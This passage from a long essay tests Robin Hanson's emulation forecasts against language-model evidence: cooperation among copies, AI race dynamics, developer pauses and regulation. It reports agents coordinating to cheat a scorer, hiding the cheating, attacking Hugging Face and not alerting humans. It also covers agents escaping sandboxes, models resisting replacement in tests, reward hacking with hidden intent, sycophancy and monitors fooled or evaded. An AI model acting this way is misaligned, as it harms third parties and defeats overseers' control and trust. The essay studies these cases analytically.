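In the first version, selfish players cooperated more with a supposed copy, as the calculation above would suggest. Players with collective instructions cooperated less, which neither that calculation nor loyalty explains. In the second version, all the effects were smaller and three changed direction. The models rarely mentioned playing against themselves, even when asked for their reasoning, which weakens one possible explanation for the difference, that they had to write out an argument about copies before they could act on it.

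Long and Teplica then had four actual copies of one model play together. With collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more per round when told the others were copies. With selfish instructions, Llama contributed less when told this, and Qwen contributed more. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. The players were copies whether or not they were told, so the experiment measures the effect of telling them and can't show whether copies cooperate better than strangers.

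*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares how 25 models treat their own copies with how they treat other models. Most cooperated with their copies about as much as with other models, or more. Favoritism isn't needed to explain this, because two copies of a model that returns cooperation will cooperate even if neither recognizes the other. Anthropic's leading models, for example, always cooperated with a partner programmed to cooperate, but cooperated much less with one programmed never to.

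Copies can also make the same selfish choice. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, for 10 rounds of a similar game. Groups with more copies of o1 cooperated less and earned less. Four copies of o1 share the same weights, just as four copies of GPT-4o do, so identical weights don't guarantee cooperation.

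### Favoring and protecting copies

Models sometimes favor their own work when they judge it against others'. Long and Teplica cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which models that graded summaries were biased towards their own. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could tell their own text from text by people and other models. After further training, the models that recognized their own text better also favored it more, even when people would have rated the texts similarly. But Davidson and colleagues found that models could not consistently pick out their own earlier answers. The models seemed to pick whichever answer they judged best.

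A model may favor its own text simply because it writes and judges by the same standards, but the effect on a market could still resemble loyalty. Hanson expects leading clans of emulations to discriminate against less common ones. Similarly, a company that lets a model choose between competing agents' work could accidentally favor that model's lineage.

Protecting another model from deletion would be stronger evidence of loyalty. Some Claude models misbehaved to avoid replacement in fictional test scenarios, but those tests don't provide this evidence because the models themselves faced replacement. A test of loyalty would keep the situation the same and change only what faces deletion: a copy of the agent, another developer's model, or an ordinary program that the agent needs for its work. If the agent protected the program as readily as the copy, the copy's usefulness would explain the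 behavior better than kinship.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, copies cooperated on a much larger scale. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts.

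Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They worked together to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. Many also looked for ways to hide their cheating from the scorer.

The group developed a division of labor. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents also agreed on ways to reserve shared resources, pause one another's work and veto plans. METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

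Their coordination also failed in ways that support Hanson's argument. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Another asked everyone to wait but found that its shared files had changed anyway, and a third accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Nearly all of the agents ran on the same weights, but they still needed owners, deadlines and signatures to coordinate.

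### Who joined and who did not

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 because another agent had given them an assignment, and 21 to help peers or the group. Some agents had several motives. Other AI agents classified the reasoning, and METR did not have time to check their work in detail.

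Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which resembles the sacrifice in Shulman's superorganisms. They usually had little to lose, since recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up, and many volunteers believed they could no longer pass. One concluded that sacrifice was rational because its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one of these experiments dropped its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed too high. Still, agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and METR noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work.

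Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had found the message board at least four hours before it began, more than 90 percent joined, so at most about 50 did not. The gap between 1,200 and 700 is a poorer guide to how many refused, because the agents started and stopped at different times. METR quotes one agent that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. A small fraction of agents kept to their own tasks, but little is known about why the others didn't take part.

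Many of the agents that joined knew the attack was outside their assignment. One agent limited its actions for ethical reasons but didn't stop. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

### Why the agents cooperated

One possible explanation is that shared weights gave the agents a shared goal of helping one another. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and many wrote about helping "peers" or "the collective". But the remaining 5 percent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that agents running different models on different tasks could all use the message board. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. An agent trained to help any collaborator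 would behave much like one loyal to its copies, and telling them apart would require comparing how readily the agent helped its copies and other agents.

Similar reasoning could also have led the agents to the same choices independently, just as different models often give the same wrong answer. The incident provides good evidence of this. The agent that founded the main message board didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately, about five hours apart. Agents often immediately understood very short messages, which METR suggests may be because they were similar models working on similar tasks.

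But similar reasoning can't explain the timing of the attack. Participation rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent of the agents on the board after one of them confirmed that the attack worked, so messages spread the plan much faster than agents were discovering it on their own. Agents also used messages to share instructions and experience. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent became a key coordinator of the projects to cheat the scorer, while others took the lead in coordinating the attack itself. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents had already left notes for one another during training runs in May.

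The best-supported explanation for the attack is that the agents reasoned alike and shared context. They faced similar problems and had similar ideas, and the message board let them act together. Loyalty between copies may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the attack. Giving copies conflicting tasks would be a better test of loyalty, because agents that merely reason alike would then have less reason to help one another.

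### Kinship and likeness

Biologists explain sacrifice among relatives with Hamilton's rule, which states that selection favors helping a relative when

r · B > C

Here r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, B is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and C is the number the helper loses. Full siblings have an r of one half and exact copies an r of 1. An em who gives up her life to save two copies leaves the clan with one more member than if she had saved herself, so the willingness to make that sacrifice can spread.

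Cooperation between instances of a language model spreads their weights only if people decide to run more copies. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the internal model and closed off researchers' access to it. The agents' cooperation therefore led people to stop running their weights, whereas a successful clan of emulations gets copied more. A developer can still make cooperation more common by training agents to work in teams, but cooperation would then spread because it is useful to the developer or its customers.

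Instances can act alike without any loyalty to one another because they come from the same training. This complicates the use of copies as monitors, which Shulman hoped would make treaties enforceable. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, some of which came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The instances doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and they may have misled METR on purpose, a possibility it couldn't rule out. Even an honest monitor may overlook misconduct if it finds the same excuses convincing as the agent did. A model from another developer would be a better monitor if it doesn't share the agent's blind spots.

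## Developers' conduct under competition

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could switch off the model behind most of the agents because it controlled the weights. Nobody has that power over the emulations in Hanson's scenario. If one country bans the copying of extremely compliant workers, another can allow it and get cheaper labor. In a multipolar world, where no power can set terms for the rest, competition would therefore decide which minds get copied. Only strong global coordination, backed by heavy surveillance of computers, could prevent this. The corresponding prediction for AI is that developers will train whatever sells and cut safety work whenever a rival might otherwise get ahead.

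### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

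Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so at e = 1 losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters most, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Since a win is worth 0.8 on average and a loss is worth nothing, this adds 0.008 to the team's expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point less likely to succeed, which subtracts 0.005. Both teams therefore cut safety until they reach 0.5, where the amounts added and subtracted are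 both 0.005.

The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team has a 25 percent chance of success. If both had kept to complete safety, each would have had a 50 percent chance. For any number of teams that know nothing about capabilities, the safety level is

s = µ/(e · n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the more capable one wins, but its safety level can't exceed its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a leader that chose a safety level above 0.2 could lose to a rival that took no precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster. The table gives average risks calculated from the paper's formulas.

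| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk falls when skill matters more or when teams care less about losing. Adding teams usually raises risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table.

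Teams in the model choose their safety levels once, without knowing how careful the other teams are, and the race has one winner. Actual AI developers release new systems every few months, so they can respond to what rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams that trusted one another could agree to take fewer risks.

### What raters, voters and scorers rewarded

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The company explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the effect of an older one that had limited flattery. People who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests found no problem, but none measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers felt that the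 model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later said was the wrong decision.

Users supplied the ratings in this case, but OpenAI decided how much weight to give them and whether to listen to its testers. OpenAI didn't blame competition in its account, although a company that competes for users has an obvious reason to trust signs that people like its product. The withdrawal is as important as the mistake, because one company could replace the flattering variant for all its users within days. Nobody could do that if thousands of independent employers had each bought copies of a flattering em.

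Public leaderboards create a more direct contest. On LMArena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place. Meta released a different version, which later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Choosing the best of so many variants inflates the score even without tuning. If 27 equally good variants had scores with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

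In reinforcement learning, software often selects which behavior to reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a model being trained to write code that passes a set of tests. It learned to end the program early or skip the tests, and the scoring software recorded a pass. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Neither customers nor OpenAI wanted this behavior. Competition may still have contributed, because a developer that has to release its next model within months has less time to find faults in its scoring software.

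### A pledge that depended on rivals

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped this promise in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and careful ones would be less able to do useful safety research.

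This closely matches the result for two teams that know each other's capabilities, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It is also good evidence for the pessimistic prediction, since a company founded to make AI safer gave up its strictest commitment and cited competitors as the reason. Anthropic could reply that a promise it would have had to break was worth little.

### The pauses of 2026

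Developers did nevertheless stop some of their work later that year.

| Began in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A model gained internet access |
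| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

None of these was a complete halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs stayed on hold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". In the third case, OpenAI held back one version of Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), but it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

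During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on October 1.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. But a developer that is short of chips may lose less from a pause than this suggests, because it can use some of the idle training chips to serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*,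 reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much compute.

OpenAI paused after its models had already caused trouble, so its pauses can't show whether it would slow down without a visible failure. Anthropic's delay is better evidence on this point. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denying that any incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A typical leader stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, only a week longer than the delay.

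Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It began to revise its pretraining data and its reinforcement-learning environments, where models can learn to game tests. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and was going to use the chips for their later training anyway. Another thought an insider would expose such a trick after such a public announcement.

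The delay might fit the race model. A third commenter suggested that Chinese developers had fallen further behind because US companies had made their models harder to distill, and pointed out that OpenAI had slowed down too. If Anthropic felt less threatened, the race model would predict more caution. A better test would be a long delay by a developer that had just lost its lead.

### Proposals to slow down together

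Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there were still no formal agreements to slow down in August 2026. At a staff meeting the following month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui. Amodei (2026) then proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman soon agreed that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators.

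The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed that month, called for outside auditors and better internal controls, but it is voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for binding law instead. He wants mandatory audits, embedded evaluators, and risk assessments before training, internal use, and release. Under his proposal, regulators could also stop training or deployment when a model's safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

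His most unusual proposal would slow AI research done by AI by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security research. If a developer finished such a model every four months, the 14-day rule would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for about 12 percent of the time, and a 60- to 90-day rule would keep it out for 50 to 75 percent. The developer could presumably still use its older models.

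On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model assigned to each of the N correct tokens. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. But if a model splits text into longer tokens, each prediction is harder, so its perplexity can be higher even if it predicts the same text equally well. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes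 their models hard to compare.

OpenAI plans to publish its own perplexity figures over time. In the race model, publishing capabilities usually increases the danger. But OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would stop cautious developers from falling behind. A developer that could see its rivals taking precautions would have less reason to cut its own, so publishing safety practices could reduce the danger even if publishing capabilities raised it.

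Developers may not be free to make such an agreement themselves. UA.News notes that a joint slowdown could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. The concern is reasonable, because a slower pace would also give every developer longer to recover its training costs. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would benefit developers financially, according to UA.News. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

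### Laws, recruits and customers

Existing law already puts some limits on how developers compete. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The European Union's AI Act is stronger because the European Commission can make a developer restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. Neither law gives regulators a general power to stop training runs, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants them to have.

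In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits will restrain a developer that wants to get around them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 while keeping a separate one as its real policy. He also thinks developers haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

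Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few of these messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job. Still, skilled researchers are scarce, so developers have good reason to care what they want.

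Customers who pay for reliability can push developers in the same direction. A business loses money if its agent deletes files or reports work it hasn't done, and the business can switch to another developer. Reliability may be part of why customers already pay extra for closed models. This pressure works best when the customer suffers the damage. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which wasn't their customer and couldn't have protected itself by choosing a different model.

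### A handful of companies and two governments

The prediction about emulations assumes that copies can multiply on any free hardware, often under their own control. Frontier AI is much easier to observe, because leading models need scarce chips that mostly belong to a few companies, and people decide how many copies to run. A regulator could begin with those companies and their data centers instead of watching every computer.

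Outside inspectors can catch problems that a developer has missed, but only after the developer lets them in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

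AI with open weights fits the prediction more closely, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. A regulator would have to act before release or monitor everyone with enough hardware to run the model.

Control over training may also get harder with time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number by a factor of three each year. After four years, it would take only about 1,200 chips. Regulators would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to keep careless developers from training an equally capable model, and the surveillance would come to resemble what the prediction about emulations requires.

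Rival states are a more immediate obstacle. Amodei believes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he estimates that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By these figures, the United States would lose its lead if it alone took all of that time. He wants export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead, and cooperation with China on safety. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of agreeing to limit training.

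Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

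## How the emulation forecasts fared when language models came first

Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before the AI that companies and governments are now thinking of slowing down, perhaps centuries before. He made two separate claims. The first is that if people can copy human minds before they can build equally capable AI, an emulation economy will follow, with low pay and dominant clans. The second is that emulations will come first. Nobody can test the first claim directly until someone builds an emulation, but there is already a good deal of evidence about the second.

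### Why Hanson expected emulations first

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson considered what would happen if brain emulations arrived before other human-level AI, a scenario he called "rather likely". He reasoned that the brain is one of the most complex systems we know, so designing something equally capable might be among the hardest design tasks people ever face. Computers could match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. He also wrote that if loyal, human-level AI came first, having it would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and there would be hardly any point in working except for pleasure.

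Hanson later gave rough numbers for the timing in a talk about *The Age of Em*. He said he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to cover the whole distance, while he guessed that emulation would take roughly one. AI would cover another 25 to 50 percent of the distance in that century. This roughly fits the book's assumption that AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, although it leaves out the progress the field had already made.

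Robin Hanson cared less about when ems would arrive than about whether they would come before other human-level AI. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he expected ems to come first, even if they took many centuries, because he thought reaching human-level AI by the usual methods would take longer still.

In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander found this case weak. He pointed out that published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers put human-level AI less than 50 years away. Hanson set the surveys aside in favor of informal conversations, yet he doesn't seem to have asked any neuroscientists when emulation might work. Alexander also argued that engineers usually build a working technology before they can copy the biological version. They built cars without artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings.

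The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that progress won't speed up. If AI covers 5 percent of the distance to human level in the next 20 years, but the pace doubles every 20 years, it gets there in under 90 years instead of 400. If it starts at 10 percent, it takes about 70 years instead of 200. Both results fall within the century that Hanson allowed for emulation. Hanson argued that extra research funding usually brings much less than a proportional gain in progress, but Alexander found that the study Hanson cited was about government funding of crop research.

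### Where the two technologies stand

Ten years after the book, some experts have quickly changed their minds about AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the singularity (a period of runaway technological change driven by AI) has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

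Aaronson's and Karpathy's reports come from mathematics and programming, where AI is especially strong, and people still do most of the world's paid work. Even so, Hanson's rate implies that AI covered only 2.5 to 5 percent of the distance to human level between 2016 and 2026, which is very hard to reconcile with those reports. The researchers he asked may have described the previous 20 years correctly, but that pace was a poor guide to the next ten.

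Emulation has progressed much more slowly. Besides cheap parallel computers, it needs detailed brain scans and good models of each kind of brain cell. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a map of one cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Researchers also need recordings of working brains to test the cell models, and those recordings are still incomplete for every animal. In 2016, Alexander described "a litany of failures" in attempts to simulate even a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons.

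Computers are closer to what emulation needs. For an example in his 1994 article, Hanson assumed that a brain model at human speed takes 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. One H100 chip performs about that many simple operations a second, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so an em would need about 1,600 chips. Renting them would cost more than $6,000 an hour at list prices. On these figures, a working brain scan today would produce a very expensive worker, though the real requirement could be far higher or lower, depending on how much detail the model has to include.

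The forecast that emulations would come before human-level AI now looks unlikely to come true, though it still could if AI stalls short of that level for many decades.

Hanson's 1994 premise was more accurate than the conclusion he drew from it. He contrasted copying a brain without understanding it with designing intelligence from scratch, and he was right that nobody would soon learn to write a mind by hand. But language model developers found a third method, training a network. Like Hanson's programmer who moves software to a new machine, they get something that works without knowing how it works, but they don't need a brain scan.

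### Hanson's confidence and later views

Alexander quotes the book as expecting the analysis to be useful in at least 10 percent of all futures, but when Hanson quotes the passage in a later Overcoming Bias post, the figure is 5 percent. Both versions give 30 percent for futures in which his key assumptions hold. If we treat these minimums as his actual estimates, and the analysis is useful only when the assumptions hold, the assumptions have about a one-in-six chance of being true using the lower figure, or one in three using the higher.

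In the same post, Hanson raises his figure for all futures to 80 percent. This leaves a 20 percent chance for everything that could go wrong, including nobody ever building an em. He became more confident partly because he decided that ems could still find plenty of work if AI already did most jobs.

Hanson argues that an old technology survives when the new one's advantage varies a lot between uses compared with its average size. Asphalt has almost entirely replaced gravel on busy roads, but people still walk, build with wood and wear wool. Mental work is extremely varied, so he would expect human minds to keep many tasks for a long time if they didn't have to run on brains, which hardly improve while computers improve fast. Ems run on the same hardware as AI, so he predicts they would take back many tasks that humans had recently lost.

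A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose AI's advantage over people varies across tasks along a bell curve, with an average two standard deviations above zero. People are better value on only about 2 percent of tasks. If 1.5 of those two standard deviations come from hardware, which ems would share, ems face an average gap of 0.5 and are better value on about 31 percent. Hanson thinks his scenario would still be relevant if ems earned just 10 percent of world income. If all tasks paid equally, ems would fall below that share once the software gap exceeded about 1.3 standard deviations.

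Whether the order still matters therefore depends on how good brain software is compared with AI software. Hanson thinks the brain is remarkably well integrated, while artificial software consists of separate modules that are quicker to build but decay faster. He expects that AI would need unrealistically large investments to catch up on the tasks that brains do best. His description of artificial software fits conventional programs better than language models, since a language model is one network that learns many skills together. Developers are also spending on a scale that might once have seemed unrealistic, as Anthropic's accounts show. If emulation takes another century, AI software will have had that time to improve, while ems would start with roughly the brains people have now.

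Hanson's argument also assumes that no single team will suddenly invent AI that outperforms everyone else's at nearly everything, a scenario he calls "pretty crazy". So far he has been right, since the leading model changes every few weeks and several developers' models remain close in ability. However, he expected broad ability to come from slowly collecting many specific tools, but much of it came from one general method that several companies adopted.

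He offers to bet on his 80 percent at even odds. The claim is roughly that, within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, ems will earn more than some share of world income, and the book will be a useful guide to that period. He specifies neither the number of doublings nor the share. The bet also sets no date by which ems must become that cheap, so he can't lose it as long as they remain expensive or impossible, although his 80 percent is supposed to cover those futures too.

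Hanson has kept to long timelines since language models became popular. In a March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he expected a transition to an economy dominated by AI sometime in the next few centuries, perhaps through emulations or perhaps through "more alien forms". He compared the alarm about ChatGPT to earlier scares about automation, which he said had recurred roughly every three decades since the 1930s. He also thought it was an odd time to worry, because chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. That was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2023, but by July 2026 the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to hide their cheating from a scorer.

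The same year, Hanson (2023) suggested in *What if Cheap Emulations?* that the age of emulations could begin in the next century. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and is "pretty sure" it won't arrive in the next thirty years. He guesses that emulations are a bit more likely to get there first than AI based on language models. In 2026, he gave a talk on *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

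He chose such a late date because AI earns very little compared with human workers, and its share of world income has long risen very slowly. By this measure, he can still defend his position. Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026 is less than 0.05 percent of world output. But the company's half-year revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, so a small share today is weak evidence that the share will stay small over the next few years. Income can also understate how much work AI does. If AI did work that people are now paid $1 trillion to do, at a hundredth of the price, it would bring in only $10 billion.

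### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson thinks the world economy would double about every month in the em era, compared with about every 15 years now, by his estimate. Growth is slow today because factories can make machines quickly but can't make workers, and more machines are of limited use without people to run them. If factories could make labor as fast as they make other capital, the whole economy could grow as fast as its factories can produce. The speed at which ems run contributes little to this growth.

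Hanson's first argument for the one-month figure is based on how quickly machines could copy themselves. Caplan, writing at Econlib, quotes the book's example of a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took as long to make, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson also notes that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build.

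His second argument extrapolates from the history of growth. The table uses the doubling times from his talk, and its last row applies the two earlier speedups to the present economy.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 3 to 12 weeks | 67 to 250 times |

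The passage Caplan quotes from the book gives one week to one month, somewhat faster than these rounded figures imply. Two past speedups are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson himself calls this a weak clue.

Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning, regulation, or shortages of natural resources or suitable sites could slow construction. If ems were bad at even one crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's annual growth rate, which would cut the economy's doubling time from Hanson's figure of 15 years to a little under eight.

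Much of this disagreement is about whether fast-growing inputs can replace slow ones. Suppose 90 percent of inputs, measured by their share of costs, can double every month, but the other 10 percent double only every 15 years. If businesses can substitute between them as easily as in Hanson's growth model, output doubles about every five weeks. If every product needs both in fixed proportions, output takes 15 years to double. With cautious assumptions, Hanson's model gave a doubling time of 18 months, far longer than the figure in his book.

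Economists who study today's AI disagree along similar lines. In an interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano expects a change as big as the industrial revolution but thinks weak links will hold back growth. AI might invent any number of cancer drugs, for example, but each would still need years of clinical trials. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026) reports a warning from Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

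World output has recently grown by roughly 3 percent a year, which would double it in about 23 years. Hanson's forecast is about an economy that can manufacture nearly all its workers, so this growth rate doesn't refute it. The supply of AI workers is better evidence, and so far it supports Caplan. Anyone can start another agent in seconds while chips are available, but Anthropic has to buy compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and some new data centers have to wait for a grid connection. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so a delay of 12 to 18 months would take up most of it.

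### Are language models partial emulations?

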